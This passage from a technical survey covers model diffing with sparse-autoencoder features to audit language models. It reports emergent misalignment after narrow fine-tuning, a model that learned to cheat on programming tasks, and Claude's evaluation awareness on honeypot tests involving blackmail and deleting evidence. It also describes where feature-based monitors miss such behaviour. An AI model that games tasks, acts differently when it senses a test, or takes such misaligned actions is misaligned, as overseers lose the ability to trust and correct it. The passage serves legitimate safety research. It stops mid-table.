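Subtracting the feature from the misaligned models improved their behavior to different degrees. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on incorrect legal information. Strong steering in the positive direction sometimes produced answers that were incoherent or stopped abruptly. Steering GPT-4o with the feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, whereas steering with the feature for sarcasm and satire did.

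Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would activate a toxic character. They steered the original model with the feature and measured how well the steered model predicted each training dataset. The model's loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. So increasing this feature alone helps the model imitate bad advice. Their explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned during pretraining, and that the character's other habits come with it.

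### Predicting which models are misaligned

In OpenAI's experiments, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the activation rose substantially with as little as 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Clear misalignment appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% on the same test.

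The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI chose the feature partly because it became more active in the same misaligned models. The models' training data was also similar and came mostly from one pipeline. Models that OpenAI fine-tuned on human-written data sometimes gave mildly misaligned answers, but the toxic persona feature was not very active in those models. Wang and colleagues think these answers have a different cause, since the answers came mainly from models that had become incoherent. A monitor that used only this feature would still have missed them.

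*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment in its narrow fine-tuning experiments was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that there was only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. Misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a few good examples, much as OpenAI's had after 120 examples of secure code, but the apparent recovery depended largely on the lengths of the responses in the training data. OpenAI's result may therefore not carry over to other models and datasets.

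An auditor would usually not know which behaviour to look for, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead. The toxic persona feature fell from 10th to 58th place, and the three main sarcasm features stayed in the top 100. An auditor who read the labels of 100 features could therefore have found all four. But the steering step still needs a test for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew about the behaviour, a grader could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes.

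### Features that fell

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, researchers took the 1,000 features that had decreased most in the misaligned models and tried adding them back. Many of the ten that best suppressed the misalignment responded to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text.

Among the features that had fallen, the one that fell furthest was also the most effective. Adding it back reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature, and in chats it was most active at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

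Many of the helpful features worked well in only one direction. Adding them back made misaligned models behave well, but removing them from the original GPT-4o caused little misalignment. The toxic and sarcastic features worked in both directions. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the toxic features drive misalignment and the helpful features protect against it. Testing features only by whether they can make a good model behave badly would therefore miss many of the protective ones.

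### Replications in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found similar features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning both on bad medical advice. Their ranking used only the last token before the answer. They averaged each model's activations there, subtracted one average from the other to get a vector $\delta$, and scored each feature by the cosine between $\delta$ and its decoder vector:

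$$s_i = \frac{\delta \cdot d_i}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

This score doesn't use the encoder, so the threshold effects described in the previous section can't distort it. But a feature can score well because its decoder vector happens to lie close to $\delta$, even if the feature is never active on these prompts.

Among the 200 highest-scoring features, Arditi and Chen found some for evil characters in jailbreaks, psychological manipulation, sarcasm and fictional villains. Removing ten such features from one layer of each model reduced misaligned answers significantly but not to zero. The top-200 lists were fairly stable when they repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds, with 145 features appearing in all three lists for Llama and 158 for Qwen.

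In Llama, many of the features related to misalignment also rose after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though less than after bad advice. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that the original chat model suppresses these features so strongly that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression a little. Whatever the cause, an increase in one of these features is not enough to show that a model has become misaligned, and judging the size of the increase requires a comparison with a harmless fine-tune.

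The dictionary's training data also affected the results. Arditi and Chen trained their dictionaries on the chat models, mostly with a mixture of pretraining text and chats. In an initial test on Llama, they found substantially fewer misalignment features when they used a dictionary trained only on pretraining text. OpenAI's dictionary had worked well without chat data, but it had 16 times as many features and over 200 times as much training text.

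Vetter and colleagues extended the replication to four models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B, and the same versions of Llama and Qwen. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice gave misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while fine-tuning on good advice almost never caused misaligned answers. Most of the 200 features that increased most had no obvious connection to alignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of prompts and conversations. The researchers therefore read the features' labels, picked about 30 promising features per model, and steered with those.

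Steering with 25 of the 126 selected features caused coherent misalignment. The strongest was a jailbreak-persona feature in Gemma 3 27B, similar to OpenAI's toxic persona. It raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning the same model. This is good evidence that the feature can cause misalignment, but not that it explains the fine-tuned model's behaviour, because steering can push a feature far beyond its natural level. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment when added did not reliably correct it.

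A feature's rank did not correlate with its effect under steering in any of the four models. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features per model chosen at random from the same top-200 lists. In Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, the random features caused misalignment in an average of 0.06% to 0.20% of answers at their best settings, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked features. Because both groups came from the top of the ranking, the hand-picked features' advantage must come from selecting them by their labels.

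Another of their experiments shows that a feature linked to misalignment can rise without the model becoming coherently misaligned. Vetter and colleagues took 23 of the features that caused misalignment and, for each one, fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 documents that activated it most, out of a million from the web. The targeted feature rose in 21 cases, and in eight it rose enough to enter the top 200. But for the three features tested, fine-tuning on human-written documents found in the same way never caused coherent misalignment, even when the documents were reformatted as answers to prompts. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents did cause coherent misalignment, at a rate of up to 10% in Gemma 3.

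Three of the four Llama features that worked for Vetter and colleagues also appear on Arditi and Chen's list, but both groups used the same dictionary, so the two replications are not fully independent. The Gemma results, which come from other dictionaries and a different model family, are better evidence that the finding is general.

### Comparing two checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The fine-tuning in these experiments was brief and deliberately harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 applies the same kind of ranking to a commercial model's ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic compared a checkpoint from early in post-training with the final model. It trained the dictionary on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint, but does not specify whether this was the early checkpoint in the comparison. It also checked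 that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints.

Anthropic ranked the features separately on several sets of texts. Some were misalignment tests, including "honeypots", which are invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Others covered sycophancy and the model's opinions. Random chat questions and pretraining documents served as controls.

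On the misalignment tests, features for fake or fictional content were among those that rose most. A feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on the honeypots and on a research-sabotage test, third on a financial-crimes test and fifth on a blackmail test. On the blackmail test, a feature for machine-generated text ranked first and one for discussions of AI safety ranked second. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model increasingly represented the tests as artificial, a property called evaluation awareness.

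The honeypot result is the most informative because Anthropic measured activations on the prompts alone. On the other misalignment tests, it included Claude's responses. Claude sometimes remarked in them that it was being tested, so the features could have been reacting to those remarks. The labels also need some caution. An automated system wrote most of them, but people at Anthropic labeled the features the company considered most interesting. Even on the honeypots, the top ten included features for fragments of words, colons in structured data and JavaScript code.

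Ranking the features on the control texts gave very different results. Features changed very little on pretraining documents. They changed a lot on random chat questions, but the top features mostly responded to the format of a conversation, such as the colon after the label that opens the user's turn. Without the misalignment tests, the model would have appeared to be learning the layout of a chat.

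The other lists partly matched the results of Anthropic's behavioural tests. On sycophancy prompts, features for factual explanation rose, and the model had become less sycophantic. On the honeypots, a feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters fell, as did one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. No features for deception or secrecy stood out among the changes, although Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out deception.

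Anthropic had already seen signs of evaluation awareness before the diff, because Claude mentioned testing more and more often as training went on. The diff added evidence of a change inside the model before it wrote anything, and a set of features to experiment on. A separate method that exaggerates the differences between two models' output probabilities also made Claude mention testing more often.

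### Did the features affect Claude's behaviour?

Anthropic tested this by steering against the features. It used the four most notable ones from the diff, six related features found in other ways, and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 honeypot prompts, the unsteered model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less. Suppressing some of them also made it take misaligned actions, in at most 8% to 9% of cases.

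As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with vectors of the same length. This reduced mentions of testing less than suppressing the chosen features did and caused no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the result. The effect of suppressing the chosen features varied widely between tests. The rate of misaligned actions rose to a few percent at most on research sabotage and stayed at zero on financial crimes. On the honeypots, even the largest effect left the model misbehaving slightly less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases without steering.

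Anthropic also checked, without altering the features, whether their activations predicted what the model did. It sampled 1,000 responses to the honeypots from the early checkpoint, because the final one mentioned testing too often for a useful comparison. The activations were modestly good at identifying responses that mentioned testing. Among the remaining responses, they predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, and even less well when Anthropic used activations from the prompts alone.

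The steering result is compatible with weak prediction. If training raised a feature by about the same amount on every honeypot, the feature could improve the model's behaviour on average without helping much to predict on which honeypots it would still misbehave. But the weak prediction does limit the conclusion, and Anthropic claims only that these features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour.

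Anthropic has continued to use these methods in its safety reports. Its February 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "white-box model diffing", and its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview includes an analysis of how post-training affected "transgressive actions". Both also cover further experiments on suppressing evaluation awareness.

### Ranking by attribution

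In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who had both worked on OpenAI's persona study, criticized its first step in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They point out that the features that change most may not cause the behaviour. Steering takes too much computation to try on every feature, so a causal feature that misses the shortlist is never tested. Vetter and colleagues later found no correlation between a feature's rank and its effect, which supports this criticism.

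They instead estimate each feature's causal effect directly, using only the misaligned model. Let $L$ be the model's loss on a particular completion, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that text. To test feature $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, one could replace the activation's component along the decoder vector, $h_t \cdot d_i$, with its average over many prompts, $\bar{h} \cdot d_i$. If the loss goes up, the feature was making the completion more likely.

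An exact test would need a separate run of the model for every feature, and OpenAI's dictionaries have about two million. Attribution approximates them all at once using the gradient $g_t$, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the activation. The replacement changes the component by $-(h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot d_i$, and each unit of change alters the loss by about $g_t \cdot d_i$. Multiplying the two gives the attribution:

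$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar{h}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

For example, suppose feature R has a component of 5, an average of 1 and a gradient of −0.2. Its attribution is $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$, so resetting it to its average would make the completion about $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%, as likely as before. Feature S has a component of 11, an average of 1 and a gradient of −0.01. Its attribution is 0.1, so resetting it would make the completion about 90% as likely. If both features are at their averages in the aligned model, S ranks first by change in activation (10 against 4), but R ranks first by attribution.

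Some features make almost any fluent answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing remove these features by sampling a good and a bad completion for the same prompt and subtracting one attribution from the other. The prompt's activations are identical in both cases, so only the gradients differ. A feature that helps both completions equally therefore gets a score of zero. They then average the scores over the prompt's tokens and over many such pairs.

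Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared ranking features by attribution with ranking them by change in activation. They tested both on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions, and on a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs inappropriately, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature, which they call "provocative", came first in both cases. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%.

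They don't find the advantage surprising, because attribution estimates roughly what the steering test measures. They also expect ranking by activation to find even fewer causal features after broader training that teaches a model many behaviours at once, but they did not test this. The attribution estimate can fail if the gradient changes a lot between the feature's actual value and its average.

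Attribution also requires an auditor to have examples of the bad behaviour before starting. Ranking by activation requires only two models and some texts, and can reveal a change that nobody has yet seen in the outputs. An auditor can therefore use changes in activation to help decide what to look for, then use attribution to help explain any behaviour they find.

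## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

A researcher can train a second dictionary on checkpoint B to capture concepts that first appear there, but must then match its features to those in A's dictionary by similarity. Matching them by number doesn't work because reordering a dictionary's features, along with their encoder and decoder vectors, leaves every reconstruction unchanged, so training favours no particular order. Feature 512 might respond to French text in A's dictionary and to semicolons in B's. Features left without a match are candidates for what training removed or added.

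### Two measures of similarity

The cheaper measure is the cosine between two features' decoder vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{d^A_i \cdot d^B_j}{\lVert d^A_i\rVert\,\lVert d^B_j\rVert}$$

Decoder cosine similarity can be computed from the dictionaries' weights alone. It measures whether two features add similar directions to the activation, but *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that it does not test whether they are active on the same tokens.

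The alternative is to run both models on the same text and correlate the features' strengths over all tokens $t$:

$$r_{ij} = \operatorname{corr}_t\big(f^A_i(h^A_t),\, f^B_j(h^B_t)\big)$$

Matching features by correlating their activations works even if the two models represent the same concept along different directions. However, the models must split text into the same tokens. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) also notes that computing correlations requires a lot of data. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 will be active only about three times in a sample of 30,000 tokens, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

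Decoder cosines make sense only if the two models share a coordinate system, so that a given direction means the same thing in both. This is roughly true of two checkpoints separated by a short fine-tune, but not of models that started from different random weights. *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026) tested nine Pythia-70m models that started from different random weights. A dictionary trained on one model reconstructed the others' activations worse than a constant guess at every layer from the second block onward. Rotating the activations into the first model's coordinates raised the variance explained to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann found the same failure between an early and a final checkpoint of one training run, where a rotation raised the variance explained from −0.86 to 0.73. McCann calls this the most dubious part of the work, since it covers one layer of one run. Still,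 a researcher comparing distant checkpoints should check for a rotation before trusting decoder cosines.

Before any rotation, the decoder vectors of McCann's dictionaries for different models already had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93, which shouldn't happen if the models differ by a random rotation. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, and no pair of features reached a cosine of 0.7. McCann's dictionaries may all have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, which could explain the high cosines. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes a dictionary whose decoder vectors, at the end of training, still had an average matched cosine of 0.895 with their random starting values. The paper warns that decoder matching can give scores near 1 even for dictionaries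 whose features have unrelated activation patterns.

High decoder cosines therefore need a check against activations. Lim and colleagues did this for dictionaries they trained on Pythia-70m from different random initializations. The median activation correlation was 0.90 for features matched by decoder vector and at most 0.03 for the second-best matches, which confirmed that the decoder matches were real.

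### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

Suppose two small dictionaries have these decoder cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in dictionary A with the most similar feature in dictionary B. For example, A1 and A2 might both match B1 while A3 matches B3, which leaves B2 unmatched. A researcher might then report B2 as new, even if its cosine similarity with A1 is 0.8.

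One-to-one matching uses each feature once and maximizes the total similarity. The best choice here is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of $0.8 + 0.85 + 0.4 = 2.05$. Keeping the closest pair, A1–B1, would leave A2 with a similarity of 0.2 and reduce the total to 1.5. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching without trying every possibility, though its running time can grow with the cube of the number of features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took a few hours on an ordinary processor for dictionaries of 65,536 features.

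On real dictionaries, the choice of method usually matters little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried both methods in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) and got nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978. Both methods need a cutoff because they give A3 a partner even when the match is poor. Most studies set it at a cosine similarity of 0.7.

A3's best cosine of 0.4 is above chance, since in 768 dimensions a random direction's best match among 16,384 other random directions has a cosine of only about 0.14. But pairs at this level often have different meanings. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) show a feature for medical words matched to one for mathematical expressions and code, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched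 features' written labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines of 0.34 to 0.58 scored 4.1 on average, and pairs above that scored 8.3.

So B's dictionary probably has no counterpart to A3. A second dictionary trained on A might lack A3 too, so the missing counterpart doesn't show that training removed the concept from the model.

### How much two dictionaries for the same model differ

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets a dictionary's starting weights, differed. They matched the features once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The dictionaries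 shared only 42% of their features, and dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

The share of features without a counterpart fell slowly as more dictionaries were added. With nine dictionaries trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted well where it would be active, but the feature paired with it in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. If the two dictionaries had come from two checkpoints, a researcher could easily have mistakenly reported that training removed a concept about legal citations.

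Later studies mostly found more overlap, but they used different models, dictionaries and scores. The studies in the table used TopK dictionaries, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each token.

| Study | Model and dictionary size | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
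| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of 95 other dictionaries | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, 8,192 | decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both of two other dictionaries | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | average decoder cosine after one-to-one matching | 0.80 |

Song and colleagues present their result as evidence that high consistency is achievable, in contrast to Paulo and Belrose's pessimism. The results conflict less than they seem to, because an average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features match. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest had 0.5, the average would be 0.77. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Because the same pair of dictionaries can get quite different scores depending on how overlap is measured, *Stable and Steerable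 Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three overlap scores side by side.

Studies disagree about which dictionaries are most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK. So did Gerasimov and colleagues, who classed 81% of features as stable with the penalty, though those dictionaries reconstructed activations less well. Song and colleagues found the opposite, and their standard dictionaries contained many rare features that matched poorly. Other settings matter just as much. In Lim and colleagues' experiments, raising $k$ from 64 to 256 cut the share of stable features from 64% to 3%. A researcher therefore has to measure a baseline with the same kind of dictionary instead of taking one from a paper.

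Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that features will match. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. With 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to the reference's, but only 29% of the features matched by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. With 5 million tokens, 2% matched. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes cases in which reconstruction seemed to have converged while the decoder similarity between seeds was within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries. More training improves the matches up to a point, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of features still almost never reappeared after 10 billion tokens.

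The features that fail to reappear tend to be minor. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they were active less than half as often as stable features, and that deleting four times as many of them did less damage to reconstruction. Their labels more often described fragments of words. Their instability is less of a concern for someone who wants a rough picture of a model than for an auditor, who may be looking for something rare, such as a response to a secret trigger. A convincing label isn't enough to show that a feature reflects something the model learned. When the same researchers trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labels could still score well, but nearly all the stable features disappeared.

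### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Some matches fail because two dictionaries divide the same concept differently. In feature splitting, one dictionary has a single general feature and another has several specific ones. Suppose A's dictionary has a feature for bridges with decoder vector $(1, 0)$, and B's has one for suspension bridges, $(0.6, 0.8)$, and one for all other bridges, $(0.6, -0.8)$. Each of B's features has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with A's, which is below the cutoff. The comparison would show one lost concept and two new ones, even though B's two vectors add to $(1.2, 0)$, which has the same direction as A's feature.

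Activation correlations handle this case a little better. If A's feature is active at a constant strength on 1% of tokens, and B's two features each cover half of those, each B feature has a correlation of about 0.7 with A's. One-to-one matching can still pair A's feature with only one of them. It therefore helps to also check nearest neighbours in both directions, since two B features that share a nearest neighbour in A suggest a split.

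Absorption is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues described it in 2024 with features for the first letters of words. A dictionary may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The specific feature can come to represent the first letter as well, so that the general feature is inactive on "lion". The decoder vector for "lion" then has to include some of the L direction. If it contains equal parts of the "lion" and L directions, and these are perpendicular, its cosine with a pure "lion" vector from another dictionary is 0.71, which is barely a match and would fail with a slightly larger share of L.

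Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. Longer training tends to increase absorption, but in their experiments it also increased the overlap between seeds. They found no absorption in their own dictionaries, though the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream and they had used MLP outputs. They attribute the underlying problem to the training loss, which has many local minima. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that TopK's abrupt cutoff may make this worse.

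Dictionary size also affects how well features match. Song and colleagues ran a synthetic test in which the true concepts were known. Dictionaries with twice as many features as concepts scored 0.95 for recovering the true concepts but only 0.77 for agreement with each other, because different runs kept different near-duplicates. Dictionaries with a tenth as many features as concepts scored 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement.

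Song and colleagues also found that common topics received a disproportionate share of the features. The number of features for a topic was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34, so a topic twice as common as another gets about 2.5 times as many. If a researcher trained A's dictionary on web text and B's on conversations, B's would contain more and finer features for conversation even if the two models were identical, so both dictionaries need to be trained on the same text.

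### Subtracting the baseline

To estimate how much of a mismatch comes from the models, a researcher can train two dictionaries on A and two on B, with different seeds but the same size, settings, text and data order. Let $m_0$ be the share of features that match between two dictionaries for the same model, averaged over A and B, and let $m_{AB}$ be the share that match between a dictionary for A and one for B. Suppose $m_0$ is 60% and $m_{AB}$ is 51%. Taken alone, the second number suggests that training changed 49% of the features. But 40% would have failed to match even between identical models, so the excess is only 9 percentage points. As a share of the features that a second dictionary for the same model would have recovered, this is

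$$1 - \frac{m_{AB}}{m_0} = 1 - \frac{0.51}{0.60} = 15\%.$$

This is still only an estimate, mainly because it leaves out the 40% of features that don't match even within one model. Depending on how many of those changed, training changed between 9% and 49% of all features. The figure is 15% if they changed at the same rate as the others, but that assumption may not hold, because rare features are less stable and, in some fine-tunes, more likely to matter.

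The result also depends on the cutoff. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so a feature that rotated by 40° counts as unchanged, while one that rotated by 50° counts as lost. The baseline also varies between pairs of seeds. If it could be off by 3 points in either direction, the excess could be anywhere from 6 to 12 points. Adding more pairs from the same few dictionaries narrows this range less than adding independent pairs would, because pairs that share a dictionary are not independent.

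An overall percentage doesn't show whether A3 in particular changed, so the researcher needs to train more dictionaries on each model. If A3 reappears in nine out of ten further dictionaries for A but in only one out of ten for B, that is good evidence that something about A3 changed. If it reappears in two of A's and one of B's, the comparison doesn't show whether it changed. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated such reappearance rates, but for dictionaries trained on the same model, and Song and colleagues also did not systematically test changes to the underlying model. With many thousands of features, some will show a large gap by chance, so it would be sensible to confirm the most interesting ones on newly trained dictionaries.

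Training twenty dictionaries takes a lot of compute. Lim and colleagues offer a first check that needs only one, a classifier that predicts whether a feature is stable. It uses six statistics, such as how often the feature is active, and reached an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a feature's decoder vector lies to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be the most stable. If A3 is isolated, its lack of a match in the other dictionary is therefore weak evidence of a change in the model.

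### Similar spaces with poorly matched features

Other researchers have found that different models' features are much alike. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Universality* that most features are similar even between a Transformer and a Mamba model, which have different architectures. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* whether features relate to one another similarly in different models, for example whether the features for emotions are arranged in the same way.

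Lan and colleagues paired features by activation correlation, then compared the paired decoder vectors with SVCCA, a similarity measure that ignores linear transformations. The score between the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B was 0.84, versus 0.008 for random pairs. On the same two models, Kissane and colleagues' reused dictionary failed completely. Both results can be true, because rotating or stretching the activations would ruin a reused dictionary without lowering the SVCCA score.

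The high score also covers only part of each dictionary. Before computing it, Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mostly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top tokens in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. About half of the pairs remained for Gemma v1, but only 10% to 30% remained in most of their comparisons between different models. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, only 7% remained, and the SVCCA score was 0.3. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, was only 0.25 for the Gemma v1 pair, though still far above the score for random pairs. The evidence supports a common core of features with similar relations in both models, but it doesn't show that the two dictionaries as a whole contain the same features.

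Even the features outside such a core can cover the same space. For example, a concept might occupy a plane, as the months of the year do when arranged in a circle. One dictionary might describe it with three features pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reproduce any point in the plane by combining at most two of its features. But the closest features from the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match.

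Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Features that almost never reappeared in other dictionaries were concentrated in fewer dimensions than stable ones, and the main directions covered by the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for those in others. In a synthetic test, they placed 80 concepts in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but they acknowledge it doesn't show that the mechanism accounts for all unstable features in real models.

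### Making dictionaries easier to match

The simplest remedy is to use the same seed and data order for both dictionaries. Google DeepMind used one seed for all of Gemma Scope, its public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose think this is probably why another group matched features so well between neighbouring layers. As described earlier, decoder vectors trained from a shared seed may match because they never moved far from their common starting point, so the matches need checking against activations.

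Using the same seed for both dictionaries also calls for a different baseline. Training twice on the same model with the same seed and data should produce the same dictionary, so the baseline would be a useless 100%. A better control would use the same seed with a different sample of text. Sharing the data order has a similar but milder effect. Lim and colleagues note that it probably makes dictionaries easier to match, so the published overlap figures, most of which come from runs with a shared order, may be too high for fully independent runs.

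Another approach is to restrict what training can produce. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to have a dot product of 1, which removes some of the freedom that lets different seeds reach different solutions.

Researchers can also combine dictionaries trained with different random seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many such dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained few unstable features. A diff between two dictionaries built this way should contain fewer false differences. But the selection favours features that are easy to find, so it would discard a rare new concept that only a few of B's dictionaries picked up.

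Matching groups of features avoids that loss. In the example of the plane, a researcher could compare the planes themselves and find that nothing had changed. For two checkpoints, A and B, the researcher would measure how much of B's features the main directions of A's features account for, then compare the result with the same measurement for two dictionaries trained on A.

It is difficult to choose groups of features small enough to be informative. The unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries covered about 60% of the available dimensions, so a random direction would also have about 60% of its squared length inside that space. Smaller groups organized by topic give a sharper test. Lan and colleagues compared 24 paired emotion features in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m and found an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs. However, someone has to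 choose the topics, which loses some of a dictionary's advantage over a probe.

All of these remedies are meant to align dictionaries after they have been trained separately. When B is a fine-tuned version of A, a researcher can instead start training B's dictionary from A's finished one, so that each feature keeps its number.

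## Fine-tuning one dictionary to follow the model

When B's dictionary starts from A's, a researcher can compare each feature with its earlier version. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced this approach in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary report Anthropic published in December 2024. They measure how much a feature has changed by taking the cosine between its decoder vectors before and after the dictionary is fine-tuned.

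The earlier three-dimensional example shows why a decoder vector would turn. B's activation was $(3, 4, 2)$, and A's dictionary could not reproduce the third coordinate. Further training on B's activations can reduce that error by tilting the third feature's decoder vector from $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ towards $(3, 4, 2)$. Even if the vector turned all the way to that direction, its cosine with the old direction would be 0.93, so the change would be easy to miss. If the new concept often appears without the old one, a little-used feature may instead turn all the way to $(0, 0, 1)$. Its cosine with its old direction would then be 0, and the same feature number would refer to a different concept.

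### Four stages and two paths

Fine-tuning data usually contains subjects and formats that the original dictionary rarely met. If a researcher adapts the dictionary to the new model while it reads this new text, a feature may turn because of the model or because of the text. Bricken and colleagues separate the two causes with four combinations:

| | Original text | Text that includes the fine-tuning data |
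|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (new data only) |
| Fine-tuned model | M (new model only) | F (both) |

They train a dictionary at S and then fine-tune it along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each path ends in its own dictionary for stage F. The scores for feature $i$ are the cosines over the second step of each path:

$$c_i^{D \to F} = \cos\big(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{DF}\big), \qquad c_i^{M \to F} = \cos\big(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{MF}\big)$$

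By the second step of the first path, the dictionary has already adapted to the new text, so a feature that turns in that step should be reacting to the new model. This rules out features that merely learned the new text's vocabulary. On the other path, the dictionary has already adapted to the new model's activations on ordinary text, so a feature that turns in the second step should be reacting to the new text. This rules out features that fine-tuning changed even on ordinary text. A response to a secret trigger requires both a model that has learned the trigger and text that contains it, so its feature should turn in both second steps. Bricken and colleagues look for features with both cosines below 0.7.

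Some invented cosines illustrate the selection:

| What the feature tracks | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F | Selected |
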